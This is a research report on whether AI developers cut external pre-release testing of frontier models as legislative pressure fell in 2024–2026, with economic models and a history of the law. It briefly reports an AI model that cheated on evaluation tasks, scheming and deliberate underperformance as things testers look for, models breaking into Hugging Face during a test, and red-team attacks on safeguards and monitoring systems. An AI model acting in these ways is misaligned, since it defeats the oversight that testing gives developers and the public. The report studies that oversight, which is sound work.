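# External pre-release access to frontier AI models as legislative pressure receded, 2024–2026

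## What external pre-release testing is and who does it

External pre-release testing means that people outside the company that built an AI model examine it before release. It mostly covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Testers look for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on computer networks, and try to get past the model's safeguards. Leading developers have allowed this since 2023, mostly without being legally required to. The question for this report is whether they allowed less of it once binding law looked less likely.

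The forestalling hypothesis is that developers offer voluntary testing partly to reduce the chance of binding regulation. If it is right, testing should decline when legislative pressure falls, that is, when developers come to see binding rules on frontier models as less likely or less burdensome.

### The testers

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that began inside the Alignment Research Center and took its current name in December 2023. It studies AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, to find out whether developers are, as METR puts it, on track to lose control of them. In practice, it has mostly measured the length of the software and research tasks an agent can finish alone.

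Apollo Research, also independent, looks for scheming, in which a model hides its aims or abilities from the people who oversee it. In its answers for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI credits Apollo with the scheming tests on its o1 model and METR with the tests of autonomy and AI research. SecureBio works on biosecurity, and its best-known tool is the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark. Irregular, a security firm, tests models' hacking skills.

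Two testers are government bodies. UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. OpenAI (2026) described a July 2026 evaluation in which UK AISI told agents to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a hidden flag, with the model's filters against hacking switched off to show its full ability. UK AISI also attacks safeguards to test them. According to a reposted OpenAI update, *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety and security* (2025), the institute began probing ChatGPT Agent's and GPT-5's protections against biological misuse in May 2025, met with OpenAI roughly every week, and retested after each fix.

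The American counterpart is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It focuses on capabilities relevant to national security. Private testers cannot easily replace either institute in this area. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, names classified subjects as an area where a company may lack the data or expertise to test its own model.

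### One test from start to finish

An OpenAI test is the easiest to follow from start to finish, because OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with testers and METR has written at length about several OpenAI models. Other companies' terms may differ. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes non-public access as arranged through custom contracts that outsiders rarely see, with few settled standards for their terms.

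Before testing begins, the developer decides whom to invite, and the tester signs a non-disclosure agreement. Under the excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), confidential information includes unreleased models, all their outputs, the tester's own work based on them, and the terms of the agreement. In one excerpt, the duty of secrecy ends after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors money or free use of its models and says that no payment depends on the results. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR takes no payment but accepts free access and usage credits from companies.

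The developer also decides what the tester gets to examine. Usually this is a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, which may differ from the version released to the public. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies on safety, that assessors of its o3 model had early checkpoints and then the final launch candidates. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) lists access to the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (by its name, one without the usual guardrails) and the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. OpenAI also provided a setup guide for its coding software and answers to a questionnaire about risk. By default, OpenAI provides the version intended for the public and gives deeper access only where the evaluation needs it. The developer's control over access affects every later step of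 the testing. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) points out that whoever grants access holds a de facto veto over the scrutiny.

The tester has the most say in the experiments. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model released in November 2025, METR asked whether further development along the same lines could soon produce AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, or AI that can acquire computing resources and keep itself running against human wishes. METR gave the model 170 tasks, most of which human contractors had been timed doing, and fitted a logistic curve relating the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's "time horizon", the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to nearly six hours. METR then extrapolated the trend to a worst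 case of about 13 and a half hours by April 2026, still below the level at which it would expect catastrophic risk from those two dangers.

METR based that conclusion on assurances from OpenAI as well as on the experiments. OpenAI said, among other things, that no training had directly pushed the model to disguise its reasoning and that it knew of no evidence against METR's core results. METR says it did not verify these assurances. It relied on OpenAI even more when assessing GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on tasks more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours if it excluded the cheating runs. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust. It judged that the model was not far beyond the existing state of the art, based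 partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

Next, the tester reports to the developer. Lucas Sato of METR has mentioned an interim report on GPT-5 that went to OpenAI on August 1, 2025, six days before METR published its evaluation. The developer decides how to respond to the tester's recommendations. When outside assessors reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI changed part of its procedure, recorded which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it declined the rest.

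Testers need the developer's consent to publish. OpenAI's contract terms require its written approval, and the company says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy. In practice, METR has faced milder restrictions than these terms allow. According to Sato, the redactions from the GPT-5 report covered details of OpenAI's assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about the interim report, and did not alter METR's conclusions or tone. But in its account of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Developers can loosen this control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a joint assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The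 companies had the right to approve the non-public facts about themselves that went into the public text, but not the text itself.

The developer decides whether and when to release a model. A system card is the developer's published report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic writes that its decision to deploy the model was "informed by" the testing described there. Nothing in OpenAI's published terms lets a tester delay or stop a release.

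### Why testing before release is different

Once a model is released, outsiders need little more than an account to test it. In 2025, METR evaluated three sets of Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Qwen, without their makers' involvement. Confidentiality restrictions also mostly end at release, since OpenAI's terms let testers publish results from publicly available versions. Before release, outsiders need an invitation, and a developer that loses interest can stop inviting them. A change in developers' motives should therefore show up in pre-release testing.

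Early results are also more useful because they can still affect whether a developer releases a model and with which safeguards, as Anderljung and colleagues argue. Later findings can only lead the developer to repair, restrict or withdraw a model already in use. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. Testing after release is still useful because users keep finding new abilities, often by connecting a model to other software.

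Even a test before release can come too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) contrasts AI with cars and children's toys, which mainly endanger the customer, so a test before sale catches the danger in time. A frontier model can do harm while only its developer has it, for instance if someone steals it or if it acts against its developer's wishes during internal use. Testing also carries some risk. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) recounts how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test in July 2026.

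### Time, depth and coverage

Outside testing can shrink in time, in depth or in coverage, and a loss in one does not imply a loss in the others.

Time means the length of the access window, which runs from a tester's first access to either the tester's deadline or the model's release. These end points can differ because a tester may have to report some days before the launch. Anderljung and colleagues noted that GPT-4 had six months of evaluation before release and recommended at least as much outside scrutiny for later frontier models, with more as the risks grew. They warned against haste by citing the Boeing 737 MAX, whose crashes they attributed in part to rushed certification. Developers may not be the only cause of a shortage of time. Axios reported in July 2026 that fast development and the cost of computing power were putting pressure on testers.

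Depth, or access depth, is how much of the model, and how much information about it, a tester receives. It ranges from typing questions into the finished product to inspecting the model's internal workings. More testing time does not make up for missing depth. For example, a tester who cannot read the chain of thought may never notice that a model is deliberately underperforming.

Coverage is the range of models that outsiders can test and the range of testers given access. A company could give METR as long as a month to test its flagship model, yet release three other models that nobody outside the company had tested.

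METR's record shows how much these measures can differ. METR lists six evaluation reports produced in partnership with developers in 2025 and only two in 2026, on GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The developers took part in these evaluations, but not every test necessarily came before release. By this count, METR's coverage fell by two thirds. Yet the four companies in the joint assessment of early 2026 gave METR access to their most capable internal models, along with raw chains of thought and private information about how they used and monitored AI. That spring, a METR employee also finished three weeks of attacks on Anthropic's internal monitoring systems, an exercise METR lists among its work. METR's access had become deeper and much of it was no longer tied to product launches, so a count of launch-day reports would show only a decline.

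### What the public record leaves out

Nearly all the evidence about these tests consists of what developers and testers chose to disclose, and some of the gaps are deliberate. METR (2026) says that its staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, even among colleagues who know which model it is. They also avoid confirming that METR does *not* have access to something, because a series of denials would reveal what it does have access to. METR's silence about a model is therefore not evidence that METR was denied access.

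Other gaps come from the relationship between tester and developer. Companies in the 2026 joint assessment could withdraw without public notice any time before they approved the use of their private information. They could also have material about themselves removed, and METR flagged a removal only if it thought the missing facts were highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment, and that its need for good working relations with the companies influenced these choices.

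A fall in the number of published tests could therefore mean that developers allowed fewer tests, or that they allowed as many but fewer were published. Access can also shrink without changing that number. If a developer cuts a tester's time from a month to a week, the public won't know unless one of them mentions it. Dated statements about a particular model, giving the day access began or the version supplied, are much better evidence than a lack of statements, though OpenAI may have had to approve those about its models too.

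## Why a receding threat of law should thin out voluntary testing

The forestalling hypothesis comes from research on pollution. Economists have offered several explanations for why companies sometimes clean up more than the law requires. One is that companies hope to prevent a stricter law.

### Self-regulation that pre-empts law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models consumers as able to enter politics to demand regulation, much as a new firm can enter a market, but at a cost. Suppose a strict pollution law would be worth 10 to consumers and a campaign for it would cost them 6, so they gain by campaigning. If companies voluntarily provide half of the law's benefit, the law would add only 5, and the campaign is no longer worth its cost. Companies in this model invest more than they otherwise would and leave consumers better off, whereas in ordinary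 theories of market entry an established firm invests in ways that would hurt a newcomer.

Companies that reason this way offer only enough to keep consumers out of politics. If the campaign cost 9 instead of 6, they could provide a tenth of the law's benefit and still avoid the law. A receding threat should therefore lead to less restraint.

To test the theory, Maxwell and colleagues compared companies' releases of toxic chemicals with the membership of conservation groups, which they used as a stand-in for the threat of regulation. Releases fell as membership rose, which they took as evidence that companies respond to the threat. But conservation groups can hurt a company without any new law, for instance by organising a boycott, and people who live among many conservationists may prefer to buy from clean companies. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the effect of outside pressure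 in general than for the effect of the threat of law.

The result also concerns a rising threat, while the question about AI testing is mainly what happens when a threat fades, and the two cases may not mirror each other. A factory that has installed a cleaner process will probably keep it after the threat fades, but a developer can make a new decision about access for each model. Voluntary testing should therefore be easier to cut back than pollution control.

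Some evidence suggests that AI companies connect voluntary cooperation with relief from law. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which examines what they told the US government about regulation, quotes OpenAI warning that state rules could be burdensome and proposing a "tightly-scoped framework for voluntary partnership" with the federal government. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. The paper interprets such requests as an offer of voluntary cooperation in exchange for regulatory relief. They do not show whether the companies would cooperate less once they had the relief. OpenAI and Anthropic also urged federal agencies to develop the ability to assess any powerful AI system quickly. They may want competent examiners, or expect an examiner without legal powers to be less burdensome than a law. The request would be odd if they only wanted to look safe.

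Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, offers a different account of schemes in which a government gives companies modest technical help and good publicity for reaching environmental goals. Lyon's model allows that governments may turn to these schemes as weak substitutes when political opposition rules out a pollution tax, whereas earlier theorists had seen them as a cheap way to pre-empt regulation. On this account, voluntary schemes could spread *because* binding measures have become unlikely. A government that has given up on an AI law might likewise put more effort into voluntary testing by its own institute, so government testers could gain access while private testers lost it.

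### What companies did with their promises

A threat of law may persuade companies to make promises without making them keep those promises. The chemical industry is the best-studied case. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% over the 1980s. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade association, launched a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt codes containing more than 100 management practices, which covered procedures and specialist staff but set no targets for emissions. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and the association did not require anyone else to check.

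King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used data from a federal register of toxic emissions, covering 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then estimated what a facility of a given size and line of business would normally emit in a given year. A facility that emitted more than this counted as a poor performer.

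The programme's first members tended to be larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than non-members, and they polluted more than similar companies. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, relative to what their size and business would predict. This difference was statistically significant in King and Lenox's main comparison but not with fixed effects, which control for lasting differences between companies. The fixed-effects test could only detect an effect from the few companies that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox therefore urged caution about concluding that the programme slowed its members' improvement, though they were more confident that it did not speed it up.

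Members did improve, however. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, and they fell faster after 1990. Most of the acceleration came from companies outside the programme, and King and Lenox suggest this may be because the programme drew critics' attention to those companies. Members may also have reported their early emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start than they were.

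King and Lenox blamed the lack of penalties. At the time of the study, the association had not expelled a single member for failing to meet the requirements, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox also warned that a common programme can act as a smoke screen, because it makes good and bad companies look alike to outsiders. This works only if outsiders cannot measure what each company does. The two researchers could, because chemical companies had to report their emissions to a public register. No comparable register lists how many days an AI developer gave its testers.

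They contrasted the chemical industry with American nuclear power, whose operators also set up an institute to regulate themselves. Joseph Rees, a scholar of self-regulation, judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The nuclear industry had fewer companies, and government regulation limited competition between them. It also had what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice gave its findings to the commission, which carried out inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

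These comparisons suggest that a voluntary programme achieves little when nobody can punish a company for neglecting it. They do not test the forestalling hypothesis directly, because King and Lenox did not measure whether companies behaved differently as the threat of law rose and fell. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a later piece for the Tuck School of Business, where he teaches, King wrote that effective programmes rely on either the threat of regulation or the coercive power of non-governmental organisations. Responsible Care itself became stricter after critics exposed its weaknesses. By 2002, when the Duke Chronicle published *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, the industry could reply that it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. If campaigners and journalists can put similar pressure on AI developers,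 voluntary testing could survive without much threat of law.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see which ones followed through on commitments to regulate themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to follow through, and Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

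These findings complicate the forestalling hypothesis. Close oversight appears to help, but a promise made under direct threat may be weak from the start. If that holds for AI, a commitment a developer made to stop a bill could lapse even while the bill was still pending.

The comparison has limits, because these facilities were already subject to a binding law and to inspections under it. A related study, *Coerced Confessions* (Toffel, 2008), examined a federal programme in which companies reported their own violations of environmental law in return for lighter penalties. A company in that programme can reduce a penalty that already exists. When an AI developer offers testing to forestall a law, that law may never pass anyway, so the developer's decision depends much more on what it expects politicians to do.

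### A worked illustration

A small calculation makes the argument more exact. It is only an illustration, with round numbers that describe no real company.

A developer chooses *a*, the number of days from a tester's first access to the model's release. Giving access costs the developer *k·a²/2*, mostly because it takes up staff time and may delay the launch. Squaring *a* makes each extra day more expensive than the last. Access also brings a private benefit of *b·a*, since testers find faults that the developer wants to fix and customers may value an independent check. A law would cost the developer *L*. With no testing, the chance of a law is *t*, the threat. Each day of testing removes a fraction *β* of that threat, so the chance of a law becomes *t(1 − βa)*. Altogether, the developer wants to make this sum as large as possible:

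*b·a − k·a²/2 − L·t(1 − βa)*

One more day adds *b* in private benefit and saves *tβL* in the expected cost of the law. It also adds *k·a* in costs. The developer should keep adding days until the extra cost equals the extra gain, which happens when *k·a = b + tβL*. The best number of days is therefore:

*a\* = (b + tβL)/k*

Let *L* be 100, *β* 0.02, *k* 0.05 and *b* 0.2. If the threat is 0.4, one more day saves 0.4 × 0.02 × 100 = 0.8 in the expected cost of the law. Adding the private benefit of 0.2 gives 1, and dividing by 0.05 gives 20 days. Those 20 days cost the developer 10 and bring a private benefit of 4. They also lower the expected cost of the law from 40 to 24, so the effort is worthwhile.

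If the threat falls to 0.1, one more day saves only 0.2 in the expected cost of the law, and the best window is 8 days. A weaker bill could have the same effect. If the threat stayed at 0.4 but the law cost the developer 25 instead of 100, the best window would also be 8 days. If the threat disappeared, the developer would still offer 4 days for its private benefit, so the forestalling hypothesis is consistent with some testing continuing without a threat of law.

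Competition can shorten the window too. Suppose the threat stays at 0.4 but *k* doubles to 0.1, as it might if rivals released models faster, making each day of delay more damaging. The best window is then 10 days.

| Threat (*t*) | Cost of access (*k*) | Days from first access to release |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 8 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 4 |

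A developer might cut its window from 20 days to about 10 because the threat had receded or because competition had intensified, and the cut alone would not show which. Raising *k* to 0.125 would produce exactly the same 8 days as the fall in the threat.

A returning threat is more informative. If *k* is still 0.05, raising the threat from 0.1 back to 0.4 lengthens the window from 8 days to 20. If *k* has doubled to 0.1, the same rise lengthens it from 4 days to 10, so tougher competition weakens the response but does not remove it. The response disappears only if *β* is zero, when the developer does not believe testing affects the chance of a law. With *k* at 0.05, that developer offers 4 days whatever the threat. In this model, the forestalling hypothesis is that *β* is above zero.

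Companies also have other motives for voluntary restraint. Innes and Sam (2008), in a study of voluntary pollution cuts, list several, including avoiding future liability, deterring boycotts and having fewer inspections. Those motives could keep testing going without any new law. But a company may also exceed the present standard to encourage a stricter one that would be harder for its rivals to meet. Such a company gains from a law, so *L* is negative, and its testing makes a law more likely, so *β* is negative too. The product *βL* is positive, as before, and the window again grows with the threat. We therefore cannot use the pattern of access over time to distinguish this company from one trying to prevent a law. Lobbying might distinguish them, since one would support the bill and the other would oppose it.

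### Free-riding, delay and appearances

The calculation covers only one developer, but a law would apply to many at once, and each would benefit if the others' testing prevented it. Lenox (2004) writes in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* that the cost of failing to self-regulate often falls on the whole industry and not on the company that failed. Each company is therefore tempted to leave the effort to the others.

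Suppose lawmakers judge five identical developers by their average window. An extra day from one developer then raises the average by only a fifth of a day. With the same numbers as before, each developer offers 7.2 days when the threat is 0.4 and 4.8 days when it is 0.1. The window shrinks by 2.4 days instead of 12, a change that could easily go unnoticed among the usual differences between launches. If the five could hold each other to an agreement, they would offer 20 days and 8 days, as before. Free-riding therefore reduces testing whatever the level of threat, and it also hides the threat's effect.

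Companies may find it hard to enforce such an agreement because, as King and Lenox point out, American antitrust rules often restrict the penalties that competitors can impose on each other. The agreement also doesn't bind companies that stay out of it. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates industry self-regulation the weakest of four ways of governing AI models in use, partly because it "binds only the signatories". Free-riding matters less to a very large company. King and Lenox give the example of DuPont, which had so much to lose from the chemical industry's bad reputation that it had reason to act even if others did nothing. The leading AI developers may be in a similar position, since a law on frontier models would be aimed mainly at them.

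Penalties for breaking a promise could also reduce free-riding. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) uses game theory to study companies racing to be the first to dominate a field through AI. In this model, punishing every company that takes risks can lead to bad outcomes for society. The results are better when companies can choose whether to commit to safety, and either their peers or an institution punish those that break their commitments. Although the finding comes from a mathematical model and not from the behaviour of actual developers, it shows how voluntary testing could outlast the threat of a general law, provided that somebody penalised developers for breaking their commitments.

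Developers may also be slow to respond. They may have contracts with testers or published safety policies that promise outside testing, and dropping a well-known tester could attract bad publicity. The voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained from 15 AI companies in 2023 were still in place after the repeal of its executive order on AI, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). If a developer wants to cut its testing window from 20 days to 8, and closes half the remaining gap at each launch, it will offer 14 days at the next launch, then 11, then 9.5.

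Such a delay makes the hypothesis harder to disprove, because its supporters can always say that the cuts are still to come. A year seems a reasonable limit, since leading developers release several models a year and each release is a chance to change the terms. A longer delay would need a specific explanation, such as a contract that had not yet run out.

The public rarely learns the terms on which a tester worked, which is a problem for the forestalling hypothesis because a developer has no reason to offer generous terms to impress people who cannot see them. The threat of law can sustain the hidden parts of testing only if lawmakers might find out about them, most likely because a tester complained to a journalist or at a hearing. Such a complaint could seriously harm the developer while a bill is under debate. Once the bill has failed, the developer can shorten the testing window, withhold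 the chain of thought and still name the tester in the system card. The testing itself would then weaken before the public saw any change, and the system card would become the kind of smoke screen that King and Lenox described.

### Observations that would count for and against the hypothesis

When legislative pressure rose and fell between 2023 and 2026 is a matter for the historical record. The predictions can be set against it whatever the dates turn out to be. These observations would support the forestalling hypothesis:

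- Several developers cut testers' time or access depth within about a year after the threat of law recedes, and the cost of delaying a launch has not risen enough to explain the cuts.
- Developers that lobbied against binding rules make larger cuts than developers that supported them. This would also help to rule out the motive of raising rivals' costs.
- Developers keep naming outside testers in their system cards but give those testers less time or information.
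- Internal documents or former employees reveal that a developer offered testing to weaken the case for a bill, or reduced it because the bill had failed. This would be the strongest evidence, since it concerns the motive directly.

These would count against it:

- Developers shorten access while the threat is still high and they have no reason to expect it to fall.
- Developers give testers more time or deeper access while the threat is low, especially if they do so without publicity. Access that lawmakers never hear about cannot persuade them that a law is unnecessary. A rise in access for government testers alone would be weaker evidence, because Lyon's theory allows a government to promote voluntary schemes when it cannot pass a law.
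- Developers shorten their own internal safety testing by about the same proportion as outside testing. A general rush to release models would explain both cuts.
- Access varies from one developer to another but does not change with the threat at any of them. Differences in company culture or in the risks of their models would then be a better explanation, although free-riding could hide a small effect.

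If the threat of law returns, the hypothesis predicts that developers will again lengthen access windows and deepen access before any new law takes effect. The increase should come within a few launches, though it may not reach the earlier level if competition has intensified. No change over a year of renewed pressure would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. An increase would be harder to interpret if a serious accident had revived the threat, since an accident also gives developers their own reasons to want more testing. The clearest case would be a threat that returned for purely political reasons, such as a change of government. Once a law requires outside testing, further access is evidence about voluntary behaviour only where a developer gives testers more than the law demands.

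## When legislative pressure rose and fell, 2023–2026

Nobody can measure legislative pressure directly, but it can be rated roughly from the texts of laws and bills and how far each one got. Pressure is high if a burdensome rule needs only a signature or is already enforceable. It is medium if officials or legislators are seriously pursuing such a rule, or have adopted one that is milder or not yet enforceable. It is low if no binding rule on frontier models has a realistic chance of being adopted.

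### The federal order and its repeal

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make companies report to the government on AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Section 4.2, Federal Register, 2023). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something harmful. Until the government wrote guidance on such tests, the reports had to include the results of any tests the company had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over events and self-replication.

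Federal pressure was medium for two reasons. Section 4.2 did not require companies to use outside testers, so they could comply by reporting their own results. The order also rested on a president's authority, so the next president could easily cancel it.

Federal pressure began to fall before Donald Trump revoked the executive order on AI. The 2024 Republican platform promised repeal, so developers had good reason to expect it once Trump won the election that November. He revoked the order through Executive Order 14148 on January 20, 2025, his first day in office, according to the notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. No bill in Congress was close to replacing it, and federal pressure was low from then on.

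The repeal removed a requirement that developers report, but it did not remove any requirement that they admit outside testers. If it led developers to cut outside testing, it must have done so by changing what they expected from later laws.

### California moves from audits to disclosure

The strongest legislative pressure of 2024 came from California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) gives cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction as examples of such harm, and names OpenAI among the bill's opponents. According to the text of the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2026. The auditor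 would have checked whether the developer had complied with the law, which is not the same as testing the model. Still, the bill would have required every covered company to let in an outsider, and for about a month it needed only the governor's signature.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. But he agreed with the bill's author that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, promised that California would "not abandon its responsibility", and wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing. A developer who read the message closely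 would have expected another bill, probably a milder one, so the veto lowered state pressure from high to medium.

The next bill, SB 53, still contained an audit requirement in mid-2025. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes amendments requiring developers to undergo yearly third-party audits of whether they followed their own safety protocols. The audits would not have started until 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law left out the audit requirement.

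Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 the stricter version. SB 53 requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. It also extends whistleblower protections. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law binds companies to their own commitments but provides no systematic way to check compliance. Enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the state attorney general's suspicions.

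SB 53, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, requires a large developer to summarise its risk assessments when it deploys a new frontier model, including "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by disclosing that. Before 2026, developers that named their testers did so voluntarily. Since then they have had a legal reason to describe the testers' role, so a mention of METR or Apollo in a system card is weaker evidence of goodwill than it was in 2024.

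### Other states, and laws about auditors

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like SB 53, it is mainly a disclosure law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. A 2026 New York State Senate bill would add provisions on third-party verification of a developer's compliance with its own framework, which suggests that the RAISE Act does not already require such checks.

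The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, which explains a federal bill, groups Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws as a closely related frontier-safety statute. The summary does not describe what SB 315 requires, so this report treats the law as a sign of continuing state pressure, not as evidence of a duty to use outside auditors.

California's 2026 legislation dealt with auditors. The mid-2026 version of the bill in CalMatters' *AB 1405* would have the state set up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bar unregistered auditors from carrying out "covered" audits. A 2025 analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee defined these as audits that another state law already requires, so AB 1405 would not make any frontier developer hire an auditor. But it could make a later audit mandate more practical, since a shortage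 of auditors was the reason for SB 53's proposed delay to 2030.

Utah legislators are considering whether to make audits mandatory and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, withdrew a bill on safety protocols and incident reports earlier in 2026 and plans to bring it back.

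The total number of state AI bills is a poor guide to legislative pressure on frontier developers. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that wants a single national standard, counted 1,134 bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. These bills cover every kind of AI, and most would not affect whether a developer lets METR examine its next model.

### Washington against the states

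While federal pressure on developers was low, Congress and the White House also tried to end state pressure. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a large budget bill. For a few weeks, developers could reasonably have thought that SB 53 and the RAISE Act would never matter. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) lists that vote as the first in a series of setbacks for the industry.

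Trump tried again that autumn, asking Congress to add federal pre-emption, which overrides state law, to the annual defence bill. According to Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025), several Republicans objected that this would intrude on the states' authority, and the party's majority leader in the House said the defence bill wasn't the best place for it. The attempt failed. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

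The order had limited effect at first. The task force existed by January 2026, but the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* describes other parts of the plan as stalled that spring, including the Commerce Department's list of offending laws. In July the Federal Trade Commission began consulting on a statement that would treat some state AI laws as pre-empted. The clearest retreat by a state was in Colorado, where in May 2026 the governor signed a weaker replacement for the state's 2024 AI Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Colorado did this before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The lawsuits may have influenced the change. Colorado's act concerned high-risk uses of AI, not the testing of frontier models.

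An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53 stayed in force throughout. State pressure was medium over 2025 as a whole and probably lowest between the House vote in May and the Senate vote on July 1.

### The European Code of Practice

The EU moved in the opposite direction from the US. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, and it entered into force in August 2024. The act sets binding rules on safety testing and incident reporting for the most powerful models, which NDTV contrasts with the lighter American approach.

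Duties for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's order. Developers of these models must reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the models from theft and evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. The Act accepts either internal or independent external testing, so it does not itself require developers to involve outsiders.

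The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on July 10, 2025, is more demanding. Signing it is voluntary. Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, while other companies must show this some other way. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to have qualified, independent external evaluators assess a model for systemic risks before its release in the EU, in addition to the company's own evaluations. The chapter also asks for adequate time for evaluations, and suggests 20 business days as a guide for most risks.

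A developer can do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is, for the risk in question, similarly safe to or safer than one that has already been fully assessed. The second is when it searched early and still found no one qualified, though it must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Both exceptions seem reasonable, since a small update to a well-studied model may need little outside scrutiny and qualified testers are scarce. But the developer is the first to judge whether either exception applies, and a company that wanted less scrutiny could present a substantial upgrade as a small one.

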